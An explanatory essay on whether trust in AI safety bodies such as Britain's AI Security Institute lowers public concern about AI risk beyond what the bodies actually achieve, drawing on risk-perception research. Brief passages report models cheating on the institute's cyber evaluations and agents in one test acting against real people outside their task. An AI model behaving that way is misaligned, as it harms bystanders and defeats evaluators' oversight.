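# How trust in safety organizations affects public concern about AI risk

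## What it means for reassurance to match the risk

A safety organization is a body whose stated task is to reduce or check a hazard. Medicines, aviation and nuclear power have had such bodies for decades, but most of those for artificial intelligence (AI) are recent. The British government founded its AI Security Institute in November 2023, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count ten other countries with something similar. By late 2026 there was also a regulator in Brussels with power over AI companies, a small number of independent testing groups, and safety teams inside the companies. These bodies may reduce both the danger from AI and how much people worry about it, but not necessarily by the same amount. Risk researchers ask whether trust in a protector lowers concern, and whether concern then falls by as much as the risk does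 or by more. They have been asking this about floods, medicines and power stations for much longer than about AI.

In the autumn of 2026, a woman in Manchester who uses a chatbot at work might be uneasy after reading that AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a computer on their own) have broken into other companies' systems. She might then worry less when she learns that a government institute tests new AI models. The AI Security Institute writes on its website that it tests leading systems "before and after they are launched". Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, went a little further in the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet of capabilities of most advanced AI*, where he spoke of working with developers to "find vulnerabilities and fix them before they are widely used".

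She has learned something true, and some relief is reasonable. How much depends on how many new models the institute gets to see, how many of the dangerous flaws its testers find, and what the companies then do about them, but she has heard nothing about any of that.

### Risk, trust and complacency

Actual risk is how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. Nobody observes it directly. Analysts can estimate it from records for car crashes, but for much of what people fear from AI they have to argue about it. Perceived risk is how likely and how bad people judge the harm to be. Residual risk is what remains after safety measures are in place, and it is rarely zero. When the woman hears about the institute, her perceived risk drops, and its new level should be compared with the residual risk.

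Pollsters usually ask about something less precise than perceived risk. In an Ipsos survey cited in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, 52% of respondents across 30 countries agreed that AI products and services make them nervous. People may be nervous because they think AI is likely to cause harm or because they simply dislike it, so a drop in nervousness is only a rough sign that they see less risk.

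Trust can also be divided into trust in competence, the belief that an organization can manage a hazard, and trust in motives, the belief that it wants to protect the public and shares the public's values. A person may think a company's safety researchers are the best in the field and still suspect that they will give in when a launch date is at stake. The same person may believe a government institute means well but doubt that it can keep up with AI development. In *Trust and Risk Perception*, a review of the research, Siegrist (2021) argued that it matters which form of trust people rely on in a given situation, as well as whether trust matters at all. Siegrist also concluded that the importance of trust varies by hazard and by group of respondents, and that most of the studies are surveys, which provide little evidence about causes.

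Over-reassurance is a fall in perceived risk larger than the fall in actual risk. Complacency is the behaviour of dropping precautions, scrutiny or demands for protection that the remaining risk still warrants. The woman would be complacent if she now let an AI agent use her work email without checking what it did, when the checks were still worth the trouble, or if she stopped caring about legal powers for the institute that the remaining risk still justified. She could also be over-reassured but keep her precautions out of habit. People also drop precautions for reasons that have little to do with reassurance, such as tiredness or a deadline. Researchers use the term risk compensation for cases where a safety measure makes people feel safer and they take less care as a result. Flood defences and safety caps on medicine bottles are familiar settings for it.

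### What the organizations can do

The UK government's AI Security Institute has £66 million a year. The government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists cyber security, biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and influence on people among the subjects of the institute's tests. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities before release, but it has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. MPs on the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote in *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026) that the institute "is not a regulator". They added that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the public and company assessments of a model's safety differ. They listed the lack of any power to restrict or halt a release among ten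 gaps in the British arrangements.

Events in September 2026 showed how much the institute's testing of new models depends on companies' goodwill. Anthropic, a leading American AI company, released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the institute. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. Later that month, Anthropic and its rival OpenAI launched further models. The White House had reportedly asked both companies to keep these from the institute until American authorities had tested them (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*). The institute regained access after 17 days. People who were reassured that month by the belief that the institute tests every new model before release were mistaken.

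In October the British government proposed a clause for a cyber security bill. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, interprets the clause as giving the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their products. In December, however, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of advanced models. His reason, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), was that Britain could lose access to technology developed overseas if it acted alone.

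The American counterpart, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), also works by agreement. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British one. It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). Companies frequently give it models with the safeguards reduced or removed so that evaluators can test dangerous abilities thoroughly. When NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses the center, announced new testing agreements in May, it described one of their purposes as "voluntary product improvements". CAISSI's officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that the center will now soften its findings to please the industry, which is a worry about motives. Others expect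 the move to bring it more prominence and perhaps more funding, which would help its competence.

A regulator can give orders. The European Commission enforces the EU's AI Act against the makers of general-purpose AI models. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations, restrict a model's sale in Europe or have it withdrawn, and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are much stronger than the British institute's, but the Commission had held them for only four months by December, and having them doesn't mean it will use them readily.

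METR, a non-profit research group in California, independently tests advanced AI models and reviews AI companies' own claims about risk, with whatever access the companies agree to give. It can publish unwelcome conclusions but cannot block a release. The terms on which outsiders should get such access are still under discussion, and are the subject of *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026).

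Company safety teams usually see the most, but they work for the people they are checking, and their power depends on the company's own rules. At OpenAI, safety staff test models, and since 2024 the Safety and Security Committee, made up of members of OpenAI's own board, has had the authority to delay a release over safety concerns. In September 2026, President Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. ABC News reported that the administration has not said how it will monitor them.

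The word "tests" can suggest stronger oversight than the British institute provides. The institute tests AI models and publishes some of what it learns, but it sets no binding standards. By contrast, American road-safety officials crash-test cars, publish the results, and set national standards that manufacturers have to meet. In January 2026 an MP or peer asked whether the institute had received the same early access to the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta as it had to one of Google's. Narayan replied that the government "does not give a running commentary on models being tested", as Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records. The woman in Manchester could not have worked out from that answer whether anyone in government had examined her chatbot.

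### An illustration with numbers

A small model helps to separate questions that tend to run together. It is an illustration, and its numbers come from no measurement.

If the risk before the safety body existed is 1 and the body removes a share *e* of it, the residual risk is 1 − *e*. People believe the body removes a share *ê* (read "e-hat"). Provided they judged the starting risk correctly, they now perceive a risk of 1 − *ê* and are over-reassured if *ê* exceeds *e*. For example, if the institute removes 40% of the risk and the woman believes it removes 70%, she perceives a risk of 0.3 when the actual risk is 0.6, so she worries half as much as she should.

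Now let people relax. Suppose that their relaxed precautions multiply the remaining risk by (1 + *k*), so that *k* = 0.3 means 30% more risk than if everyone had stayed as careful as before. The final risk is

(1 − *e*)(1 + *k*).

The body does net harm only if this product is greater than 1. Dividing both sides by (1 − *e*) and subtracting 1 gives the condition

*k* > *e* / (1 − *e*).

| Share removed (*e*) | Risk if nobody relaxes | Risk if *k* = 0.3 | Value of *k* above which the body does net harm |
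|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 1.17 | 0.11 |

When *e* is 0.4, relaxation cancels 0.18 of the 0.40 reduction in risk, a little under half, and people are still safer than they were without the body. When *e* is 0.1, the same relaxation leaves the risk 17% higher than if the body had never existed. So the worrying case is a weak body that still leads people to relax. At *k* = 0.3, a body has to remove about 23% of the risk to offset the relaxation.

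Comparing *ê* with *e* tests whether beliefs are accurate, and comparing the final risk with 1 tests whether people end up safer. People can be over-reassured and still be safer. For example, if they believe in 70% protection, get 40%, and relax by 30%, their final risk is 0.78.

The reverse is also possible. Suppose people face 1 unit of risk when they take a tedious precaution and 1.30 units when they don't. A safety body then removes 10% of all risk, and everyone knows it, so the precaution now saves 0.27 units instead of 0.30. If people think the precaution is worth the trouble only when it saves at least 0.28 units, they will sensibly give it up. The risk is then 1.17 units, higher than before the body existed, even though nobody holds a false belief. Nobody is complacent by the definition above either, because the residual risk no longer warrants the precaution. For AI, this matters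 most when one person saves the trouble and another bears the danger, as when an office stops checking an AI system's decisions about its customers.

The value of *e* depends heavily on the organization's powers. For a testing institute, *e* is the product of three factors: the share of the risk that lies in models it gets to test, the share of that risk its testers detect, and the share of what they detect that companies repair. If those are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.75, then *e* is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.30. Someone who judges the testers' skill correctly but assumes that the institute tests every model and that companies must repair whatever it finds will arrive at *ê* = 0.5. The overestimate comes entirely from mistakes about access and enforcement. If a company withholds a model until after launch, the institute contributes nothing to that model's safety before launch, however good its staff are.

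The single number *k* also obscures whose behavior changes. Ordinary people can do little about a large AI accident beyond paying attention, complaining, and voting, so for the gravest harms *k* would have to reflect mainly how employers, companies, and politicians respond to feeling less pressure. It might even be negative, if news of the tests makes people more careful.

### When reassurance corrects a fear

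The proviso about the starting risk matters a great deal. Suppose the woman had started by thinking AI was twice as dangerous as it is, with a risk of 2 instead of 1. The institute removes 40% of the risk, leaving 0.6, but she believes it removes 70%, so her perceived risk also ends at 0.6. A researcher who compared only the two falls, 1.4 in perceived risk and 0.4 in actual risk, would call her over-reassured. But she now worries the right amount, because she overestimated both the initial risk and the institute's effect, and the two errors cancel out. If she had started at 0.5 and judged the institute correctly, she would have ended at 0.3, half the actual risk, without being over-reassured.

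A drop in public concern after a government opens an institute is not in itself a bad sign. Exaggerated fear does harm, since people who wrongly think a product is dangerous go without it. The British MPs argued similarly that the country will not get the benefits of AI unless people trust it. They wanted government strategy to "maximise public trust", and they tied that aim to managing the risks better. But maximum trust is the wrong target on its own. A better one is calibrated trust, which rises and falls with how well an organization performs, so people would sometimes trust it less.

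It is hard to tell whether the public starts out too frightened of AI. In Pew Research Center surveys cited by Stanford HAI, 84% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on medical care, compared with 44% of American adults. But the experts were authors and presenters at AI conferences, who had chosen to work on the technology, and the question was about overall benefit, not the chance of disaster. In forecasts of AI's capabilities from the same compendium, the public and experts agreed in only 9% of cases, and where they differed, the public expected slower progress 71% of the time. People who underestimate AI's progress may well underestimate some of its risks too.

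### Why nobody knows the value of *e*

Officials can estimate *e* for a common harm by comparing injuries in thousands of crashes with and without a safety device. They have almost no such data for a rare catastrophe. Suppose that some AI disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, and that a good safety body would halve it. The chance of ten years without the disaster is about 90% without the body and about 95% with it. A decade without a disaster is therefore very weak evidence that the body works, although it may feel like strong evidence to someone living through it. If the harm has no precedent, the 1% figure is itself a guess.

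The risk from AI also keeps changing. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that AI models could complete hour-long software tasks more than 40% of the time, up from less than 5% in late 2023. If the underlying risk doubles while a safety organization keeps removing 40% of it, the remaining risk rises from 0.6 to 1.2 times the original level. The public is then in more danger than at the start, even though the organization is as effective as before. An observer who saw only the rising risk would wrongly conclude that the organization had failed.

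Capability tests measure what a model can do, which does not directly show how much that knowledge has reduced the risk of harm. A good score might also reflect a shortcut rather than the skill being tested. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute reported finding models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

Testing can even add to the danger. In August the institute disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people, well outside their task. It had given the agents internet access so that they would have the tools a real attacker has. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened internet access and began monitoring runs as they happened. It was ready to resume most of the work by the start of October (AI Security Institute, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). An accurate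 estimate of *e* would be reduced to account for such accidents.

Secrecy adds a difficulty that governments could reduce. When the White House settled the details of its voluntary tests of AI models' hacking abilities in August, an official did not immediately provide the measures it would use or how it would report the results, according to *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026). The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about threats mount*. Governments can have good reasons to withhold the details of a hacking test, but outsiders can form some idea of *e* without them. It would help them a good deal to know how many of the year's major models a testing body examined before release, how many serious flaws it reported to the companies, and how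 many of those flaws were gone when it retested.

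## How trust in those who manage a hazard lowers perceived risk

Most people will never see figures of that kind for AI or any other hazard. But they can form an opinion of whoever is in charge, and psychologists have argued since the 1990s that people rely on this opinion instead of estimating the danger themselves. In surveys about pesticides, nuclear power and nanotechnology, people who trust the managers of a hazard tend to see less risk in it. However, the link is small in the largest recent test, and researchers disagree about how much of it is due to trust itself.

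### From the manager to the hazard

*A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost* (Eiser and White, 2006) illustrates how trust affects perceived risk with the example of someone deciding whether to take an umbrella on a Sunday walk. In August, under a blue sky, the walker leaves it at home without asking anyone. In April, when showers come in quickly, the walker turns on the radio and hears a forecaster give a 5% chance of rain. The walker cannot check that number, but can ask whether the forecaster knows more about the weather than the walker does and is reporting it honestly. If the walker believes both, they accept the estimate and leave the umbrella at home. Otherwise, they may well take it despite the forecast.

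People who listen to a forecast don't need to know the forecaster personally. They rely on the system that trains forecasters and holds them accountable. Eiser and White call this role-based trust.

Trust can lower perceived risk in a second way when the trusted party can act on the hazard, as a regulator often can and a weather forecaster can't. *Acceptable risk as a psychological judgment* (2026) distinguishes risks that people run for themselves from risks that others control. A rock climber relies mostly on their own skill and judgment, while people who live beside a petrochemical plant depend on the company that runs it and the authorities that regulate it. *The Effect of Social Trust on Citizens' Health Risk Perception* points out that they may trust the two for different reasons, since the company created the risk and the authorities are there to make the company obey the law. Someone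 who trusts the authorities believes that they remove more of the risk (a higher *ê*), and so sees less of it remaining. For most people, AI is also a risk that others control.

These two effects of trust can oppose each other. When people trust a source of information, a warning from it can raise the risk they perceive. Trust in a protector normally makes the hazard seem smaller, as long as the protector is on one's own side. *Risk, Benefit, and Moderators of the Affect Heuristic* reports an exception from a survey about unlawful file-sharing. People with more trust in the industry and its regulators saw more risk in file-sharing, presumably because downloaders who think the authorities are good at their job have more reason to fear them.

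People who trust those managing a hazard usually see less risk in it. Siegrist, Cvetkovich and Roth (2000), in *Salient Value Similarity, Social Trust, and Risk/Benefit Perception*, surveyed students at the University of Zürich about pesticides, nuclear power and artificial sweetener. Their answers were consistent with a model in which shared values lead to trust, and trust leads people to see lower risks and higher benefits. Nanotechnology is perhaps a closer parallel to AI, since it was new and few people could judge it for themselves. In *Perceptions of risk from nanotechnologies and trust in stakeholders*, members of the public with the most trust in scientists saw less risk than those with the least trust on all six of the survey's risk questions. People who trusted politicians more also saw less risk on most of the questions.

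### Shared values and past performance

Earle, Siegrist and Gutscher built the trust, confidence and cooperation model around the walker's two questions. In the model, "trust" is a judgment about an organization's motives, based on whether people think it shares their values, and "confidence" is a judgment about its competence, based on its record. Each makes people more willing to cooperate, for example by taking the organization's advice. Trust also affects how people interpret the record, so they forgive a poor result more easily when they believe the organization means well.

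*Trust in motives, trust in competence* (Twyman, Harvey and Harries, 2008) reviews early tests of the model, which relied on questionnaires. In two studies of an agency that managed nuclear waste, people's trust in the agency correlated at 0.66 and 0.68 with how much they thought it shared their values (1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none). A survey about electromagnetic fields fitted the model less well. The organizations' past performance had little to do with people's confidence in them, while trust in their motives affected it directly. Siegrist and his colleagues suggested that respondents knew too little about the hazard to use the organizations' records, so they inferred competence from motives. A later study that compared a familiar risk with an unfamiliar one only partly supported this explanation.

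If the explanation is right, it probably applies to AI. A body such as Britain's AI Security Institute has a short record, which few people know anything about. Most people are likely to judge it instead by whether the people who work there seem similar to themselves.

Twyman and colleagues wanted to see what people do as well as what they say. They asked 152 students at University College London to estimate the yearly risk of death from activities such as hang-gliding, mining, motorcycling and taking heroin. For each activity, the students saw one figure from a government agency and one from a consumer organization. Both sources were right on average, but the standard deviation of their errors (a measure of the errors' typical size) was 5% of the true value for one source and 20% for the other. The government agency was more accurate for half of the students, and the consumer organization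 for the other half. The students made 16 practice estimates, learning the true figure after each, and then 16 more without feedback.

The researchers also varied whether the advisers shared the student's values. Each student first agreed or disagreed with five statements, such as "money matters more than most things". The student then saw a photograph and a short text for each adviser. According to the texts, one adviser agreed with the student on all five statements and the other disagreed on all five.

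To measure how much students relied on the better adviser, the researchers divided the distance between each student's estimate and the worse adviser's estimate by the sum of the distances between the student's estimate and both advisers' estimates. If the better adviser says 10 deaths per million, the worse says 20, and the student answers 14, the score is 6 / (6 + 4) = 0.6. A score of 0.5 means the student relied on both equally.

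The average score was 0.61 when the government agency was the better adviser and 0.58 when the consumer organization was, so the students had noticed which adviser was more accurate. They also relied more on the better adviser when that adviser shared their values. The two effects were separate, as the model implies, because a good record increased reliance on a like-minded adviser about as much as on one with opposite views. The researchers found no sign that students judged errors less harshly when the adviser agreed with them.

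The students made only modest use of the advisers' records. Someone who knew the size of both advisers' errors and wanted the most accurate estimate would give the better adviser about 94% of the weight, because the best weights are inversely proportional to the squared errors (400 and 25). The students had only 16 rounds to learn this, so they couldn't be expected to reach 94%, but they ended up much closer to an even split. Whether an adviser agreed with them about money or morals was unrelated to the adviser's accuracy, but it still changed whose figures they used. An AI safety organization could likewise gain influence by seeming like-minded, without getting better at its work.

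The experiment tested reliance on advice, which is quite different from the feeling that a hazard is under control. The advisers did not manage the hazards. They were also unbiased, so relying on one did not, on average, make hang-gliding seem safer.

The students distinguished between the two advisers less in their trust ratings than in their behaviour. The better adviser's share of the ratings was only 0.57 or 0.55. Twyman and colleagues conclude that questionnaires can mislead about whom people really trust, though they allow that the ratings may simply have been a noisier measure. Eiser and White found a related problem in a survey about mobile phones. People said they trusted friends and family on the risks, but also said they knew more about the risks than their peers did. Eiser and White suspect that respondents were answering an easier question, about whether they trusted their friends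 in general. Nearly all the other evidence on trust and perceived risk also comes from asking people to state their trust.

### Whether trust matters most to people who feel ignorant

If people use trust as a substitute for knowledge, trust should matter most when they know little. Siegrist and Cvetkovich (2000) asked 90 American students how risky and how beneficial 25 hazards were, how much they knew about each hazard, and how much confidence they had in the authorities regulating it. Confidence in the authorities went with lower perceived risk only for hazards that students felt they knew little about. The idea that trust substitutes for knowledge became a leading explanation of why trust and perceived risk are linked.

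Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues (2024), in *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge*, repeated the study on a much larger scale. They registered their main test in advance, which stops researchers from choosing an analysis after seeing its results. Their 1,070 participants were students in Germany and the Netherlands and paid online respondents in the United States. Each person rated 33 hazards, including the 25 from the original study, for a total of 35,310 observations.

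Higher trust was still associated with lower perceived risk (standardized coefficient −0.16, margin of error −0.19 to −0.13). The link was weaker for hazards on which people felt poorly informed (−0.15) than for those on which they felt well informed (−0.18), the opposite of what Siegrist and Cvetkovich had found. Pauer and colleagues saw the same reversal when they used only the original 25 hazards and when they used the original statistical method.

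A coefficient of −0.16 means that when trust is one standard deviation higher, perceived risk is 0.16 standard deviations lower. Participants answered on seven-point scales, and the published figures imply that one standard deviation of perceived risk was about 1.9 points. A rise of one standard deviation in trust, roughly 1.5 points, therefore goes with a fall of about 0.3 points in perceived risk. For comparison, average perceived risk ranged from 2.2 for bicycles to 6.0 for climate change. If the coefficient were a simple correlation and two ratings were drawn at random, the one with more trust would also have the lower perceived risk about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

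The effect of knowledge is smaller still. The gap between −0.15 and −0.18 is about 0.06 of a point, which can be statistically significant with 35,310 observations but is too small to notice in a person. This suggests that feeling well informed makes almost no difference to how much trust matters, and that the idea that people rely on trust because they lack knowledge has lost its main support. Pauer and colleagues think the original result may have been a fluke of a small sample. They also consider whether the internet has since made people less dependent on official sources. That is possible, but a 2022 survey cannot show what would have happened in 2000.

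The 33 hazards included nuclear power, biotechnology and social media but not AI, although the paper's abstract mentions AI as an example of a complex risk. Results varied a good deal by hazard. Asteroid impacts showed the pattern Siegrist and Cvetkovich had described, while bicycles showed the reverse. Pauer and colleagues looked for a general condition, such as how distant a hazard feels, under which the original pattern would hold, but did not find one. So it would be a mistake to assume that because AI is hard to understand, the public must rely heavily on trust in its overseers.

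Lack of control may matter more than lack of knowledge. Pauer and colleagues also used a question about whether people had less or more personal control over each hazard than they would like. The coefficient for trust was −0.13 where people had less control than they wanted and −0.10 where they had more. The difference was wider for hazards that people often encounter (−0.27 and −0.20), and there was no difference for hazards they seldom encounter (−0.17 in both cases).

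The team had registered only a vague plan for this analysis and describes the results as exploratory. Testing several combinations of variables will produce some differences by chance. But Pauer, Rutjens and van Harreveld had already found a similar pattern in three studies of COVID-19, meat-eating and climate change, in which trust in authorities predicted perceived risk only among people who felt they lacked control. If the same holds for AI, trust in the overseers would matter most for people who have to use an AI agent every day at work and have no say in how it operates.

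### Cause or symptom

Suppose a man has always disliked nuclear power. He says in a survey that it is dangerous and that he does not trust the people who regulate it, perhaps because he thinks decent regulators would have closed the plants. Both answers come from his dislike, but in the survey it looks as if distrust has made him afraid.

Poortinga and Pidgeon (2005), in *Trust in Risk Regulation*, compared two accounts of trust using three sets of data on British attitudes to genetically modified food. In the causal chain account, trust in regulators shapes how people see the food's risks and benefits, and those perceptions determine whether they accept it. In the associationist account, people start with a general view of the food, which shapes both their trust and their judgments of its risks and benefits. The data fit the associationist account better. Trust appeared to be an expression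 of how acceptable people found the food, and a general good or bad feeling about it explained much of the relationship between trust and perceived risk.

If liking a technology correlates at 0.6 with trust in its regulators and at −0.6 with perceived risk, trust and perceived risk will correlate at 0.6 × −0.6 = −0.36, even if neither affects the other. A correlation of −0.16, the size of the coefficient that Pauer and colleagues found, would require liking to correlate at only 0.4 with trust and −0.4 with perceived risk.

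Pauer and colleagues compared each person's ratings with that person's own average, so the result cannot simply reflect that some people are trusting and cheerful about everything. But the method does not remove the effect of a person's liking for a particular technology, and the figures for benefits suggest that this could matter. Trust in the authorities was associated with higher perceived benefits at +0.16, the same size as its link with lower perceived risk. Good regulators might make X-rays safer, but it is less obvious why they would make them more useful. A general liking for X-rays would produce both results. A belief that regulators approve only products that work could also do so, so the similar figures do not show which explanation is right.

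Attitudes to AI seem to be linked in a similar way. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 1,099 American adults. Perceived risk from AI correlated at −0.31 with trust in governments and at −0.39 with trust in AI companies. But trust in governments also correlated at 0.68 with trust in the companies and at 0.62 with trust in AI technologies themselves, although someone judging each on its merits could easily trust governments and not the companies they regulate. A broader index, which added two questions about whether governments have the power to regulate AI, correlated with perceived risk at only −0.12. Believing that a government can control AI therefore seems to reduce people's concern much less than the simple question about trust would suggest.

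Measuring trust before an accident gives slightly stronger evidence that trust affects perceived risk. Pauer and colleagues cite a study in which people's trust in experts and decision-makers, measured five months before the 2011 accident at the Fukushima nuclear plant, predicted how they responded to the risk afterwards. Fear caused by the accident can't have produced the trust they had already reported, but an older attitude to nuclear power could have produced both the trust and the later response. Eiser happened to send out a survey about nuclear power shortly before the Chernobyl accident of 1986. When his team went back to the same people, their attitudes had moved only modestly against nuclear power, and their views before the accident predicted their later views very well.

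Eiser and White also describe an experiment in which prior attitudes affected trust. They gave people the same good and bad news about either the nuclear industry or the pharmaceutical industry, which the public views less negatively. Bad news changed trust more than good news did for the nuclear industry, but good news had the larger effect for pharmaceuticals. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people judge a technology's managers before they form a view of the technology. It also complicates the asymmetry principle, the claim that trust is easier to lose than to gain.

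If trust lowers perceived risk, a government could calm people about AI by creating a body that they come to trust, even if the body achieved little. But if trust mostly reflects how people already feel about AI, those who dislike it will distrust the new body too, and it will mainly reassure people who were not very worried to begin with. Surveys would then exaggerate how much safety organizations can make people complacent. Both accounts could be partly true, and trust may affect perceived risk more when many people have no settled opinion about a technology.

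### What experiments have changed so far

Siegrist ended his 2021 review by asking for experiments to test whether trust influences people's attitudes to a technology or follows from them. The best test is to raise trust in a randomly chosen group and see whether that group then perceives less risk than other people do.

Twyman and colleagues varied an adviser's record and apparent values, and showed that each affected whose figures people used. *What drives trust in regulatory agencies* describes an experiment in which politicians, officials and representatives of regulated businesses read about an agency that performed either well or poorly. Performance had a robust effect on their trust, whether the agency was national or European. These experiments are fairly good evidence that a good record raises trust, and that trust makes people more likely to take advice. Neither measured whether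 people who came to trust a hazard's manager then saw the hazard as less dangerous.

Studies of AI have the same gap. Michel and Siegrist (2026), in *The Influence of Different Types of Trust, Perceived Objectivity, and Perceived Risk*, surveyed 923 Swiss adults. Those who had more trust in AI providers and in the authorities that regulate them also trusted AI itself more, and this trust was in turn linked to greater willingness to let AI take part in tasks such as medical diagnosis. Michel and Siegrist warn that their data are correlational and that other models might fit equally well. They also cite a study of self-driving cars by Liu and colleagues, whose statistical model linked trust in regulators and manufacturers to lower perceived risk, but models of that kind assume the direction of the effect and so cannot establish it.

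A Chinese survey suggests that a future experiment should vary motives and competence separately. In *Beyond Risk Reduction*, Ding, Wu and Wang (2026) analysed 6,617 people's answers about automated technology in general. Those who thought the technology benevolent saw less risk in AI. Those who thought it competent did not reliably see less risk, and those who were generally readier to trust it saw slightly more. The questions were about trust in the technology, not in the people who oversee it, and benevolence and competence were measured with one question each. Still, the result fits the common-sense idea that a very capable AI system reassures only people who think it will be used, or will act, in their interest.

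In a suitable experiment, all participants would read the same description of an AI system and its capabilities. Researchers would then randomly assign them to three groups. The first would read that the organization checking the system had caught most of the serious faults in past systems, the second that it had missed most of them, and the third only that its staff shared the participants' values. Everyone would then rate the danger from the AI system. People who read about the good record would have a sound reason to see less risk, because better checking reduces the risk that remains. People who read only about shared values would have much less reason, so a similar fall in their ratings would be a fairly clear sign of over-reassurance.

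## When visible safety measures raise concern

In an experiment like that, some participants might end up more worried than people who had heard nothing about safety checks. Someone who has never thought of AI as dangerous may wonder why a government would pay for an institute to test it. In *The Precautionary Principle and Risk Perception*, Wiedemann and Schütz (2005) described two possible effects of precautions before running what they believed were the first experiments on the question. A precaution might make a risk seem smaller by building trust in the people managing it, or people might take the precaution as a sign that the risk is real.

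### How a precaution can act as a warning

Suppose a man with no view on AI learns that his government has opened a testing institute. He assumes that officials know things he doesn't and rarely spend money without a reason, so he infers that they have seen something worrying and raises his estimate of the danger. He also lowers it by however much he thinks the institute reduces the danger. Whether he ends up more or less worried depends on which adjustment is larger.

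Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose he starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that AI is seriously dangerous. He thinks a government would open an institute with probability 0.8 if AI were dangerous and 0.4 if it weren't, since politicians also like to look busy. By Bayes' rule, the chance that AI is dangerous is now

(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 0.33.

If he believes the institute removes a share *ê* of the danger, he puts the remaining risk at 0.33 × (1 − *ê*), which is below his original 0.20 only if *ê* is above 0.4. At *ê* = 0.3 he is more worried than before (0.23), even though he believes the institute makes him safer.

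A woman who already put the chance at 80% would raise it only to 89%, and an *ê* of just over 0.1 would be enough to leave her less worried than before. Neither of them would become more alarmed if they thought the government would have opened the institute anyway. This may be why medicines regulators frighten so few people. They check every new medicine, so checking a particular pill is no sign that it is dangerous.

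The man's inference may be sound. If officials do know more than he does and he had underestimated the danger, his new worry corrects that mistake. The case is different when officials act on a suspicion that later research fails to confirm, as most health authorities believe has happened with mobile phones.

### Precautionary advice about mobile phones

Most of the experiments concern the electromagnetic fields (radio waves) from phones and phone masts. Health authorities generally see no convincing evidence that these waves do harm at permitted levels, but many still tell people how to reduce their exposure.

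In October 2003, Wiedemann and Schütz gave a short text to 246 people recruited at the University of Innsbruck in Austria. In it, an international commission called the existing exposure limits adequate. One group read only this text, while each of the other three also read about one precaution: a recommendation to keep phone emissions as low as possible, demands by local communities to keep masts away from schools and hospitals, or Switzerland's decision to make its limits ten times stricter in places where people spend long periods. Everyone then rated how threatened they felt by "electrosmog" on a scale from 1 to 7.

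All three precaution groups felt more threatened than the comparison group, although the difference for the advice on emissions fell just short of statistical significance. Judging by the published statistics, the choice of precaution text accounted for about 5% of the variation in people's answers. In half of the texts, Wiedemann and Schütz also added a sentence saying that some scientists doubted whether current protection was enough. This made no difference, which is odd because scientific doubt is the reason for taking precautions.

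However, two of the three precautions did little to protect the people reading about them. The communities' demands mainly showed that other people were worried, and Swiss limits do not apply in Austria. Participants may have felt more threatened because they learned that others were afraid or better protected. A Brazilian who reads about the European Commission's powers over AI companies is in a similar position.

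In the second experiment, with 84 people, some read about a demand that residents have a say in where masts go. They felt slightly more threatened than the others, but the difference was not significant. Their trust that the public's health was protected was lower by about half a standard deviation.

In 2000, Britain's Department of Health issued a leaflet on mobile phones that advised people to keep calls short, discourage children from making non-essential calls, and compare how much energy the body absorbs from different handsets. Barnett, Timotijevic and colleagues (2007), in *Public responses to precautionary information from the department of health (UK)*, asked a representative sample of 1,742 people about this advice. According to Böhmert (2018), in *The Public's Reactions to Precaution*, 40% to 50% said each piece of advice increased their concern, and 20% to 30% said it reduced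 it. Only about 15% had come across the leaflet before.

*Precautionary Advice about Mobile Phones*, by Barnett, Timotijevic and colleagues, describes a postal study of 173 people in which the same team repeated the question. This time 50% to 60% said the advice increased their concern. Neither study had a comparison group that received no advice, so both depend on people's own accounts of how the advice affected them. Someone who was already worried about phones might well say the advice added to the worry.

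The largest experiment, by Wiedemann and colleagues, included 3,902 students in nine countries (*When precaution creates misunderstandings*, 2013). The results varied between countries and only partly supported the idea that precautions raise concern. But they gave no support to the view that telling people about precautions calms them.

Böhmert pooled the experiments available at the time. Reading about precautions raised the perceived risk of phones by 0.14 standard deviations, of masts by 0.18, and of electromagnetic fields in general by 0.15, though the margin of error for the last figure included zero. These effects are small. Even at 0.18, someone who had read about a precaution would be more worried than someone who hadn't only about 55% of the time. The second Innsbruck experiment, with 84 people, had only about a one in eight chance of detecting an effect that small, so its null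 result for concern is not very informative.

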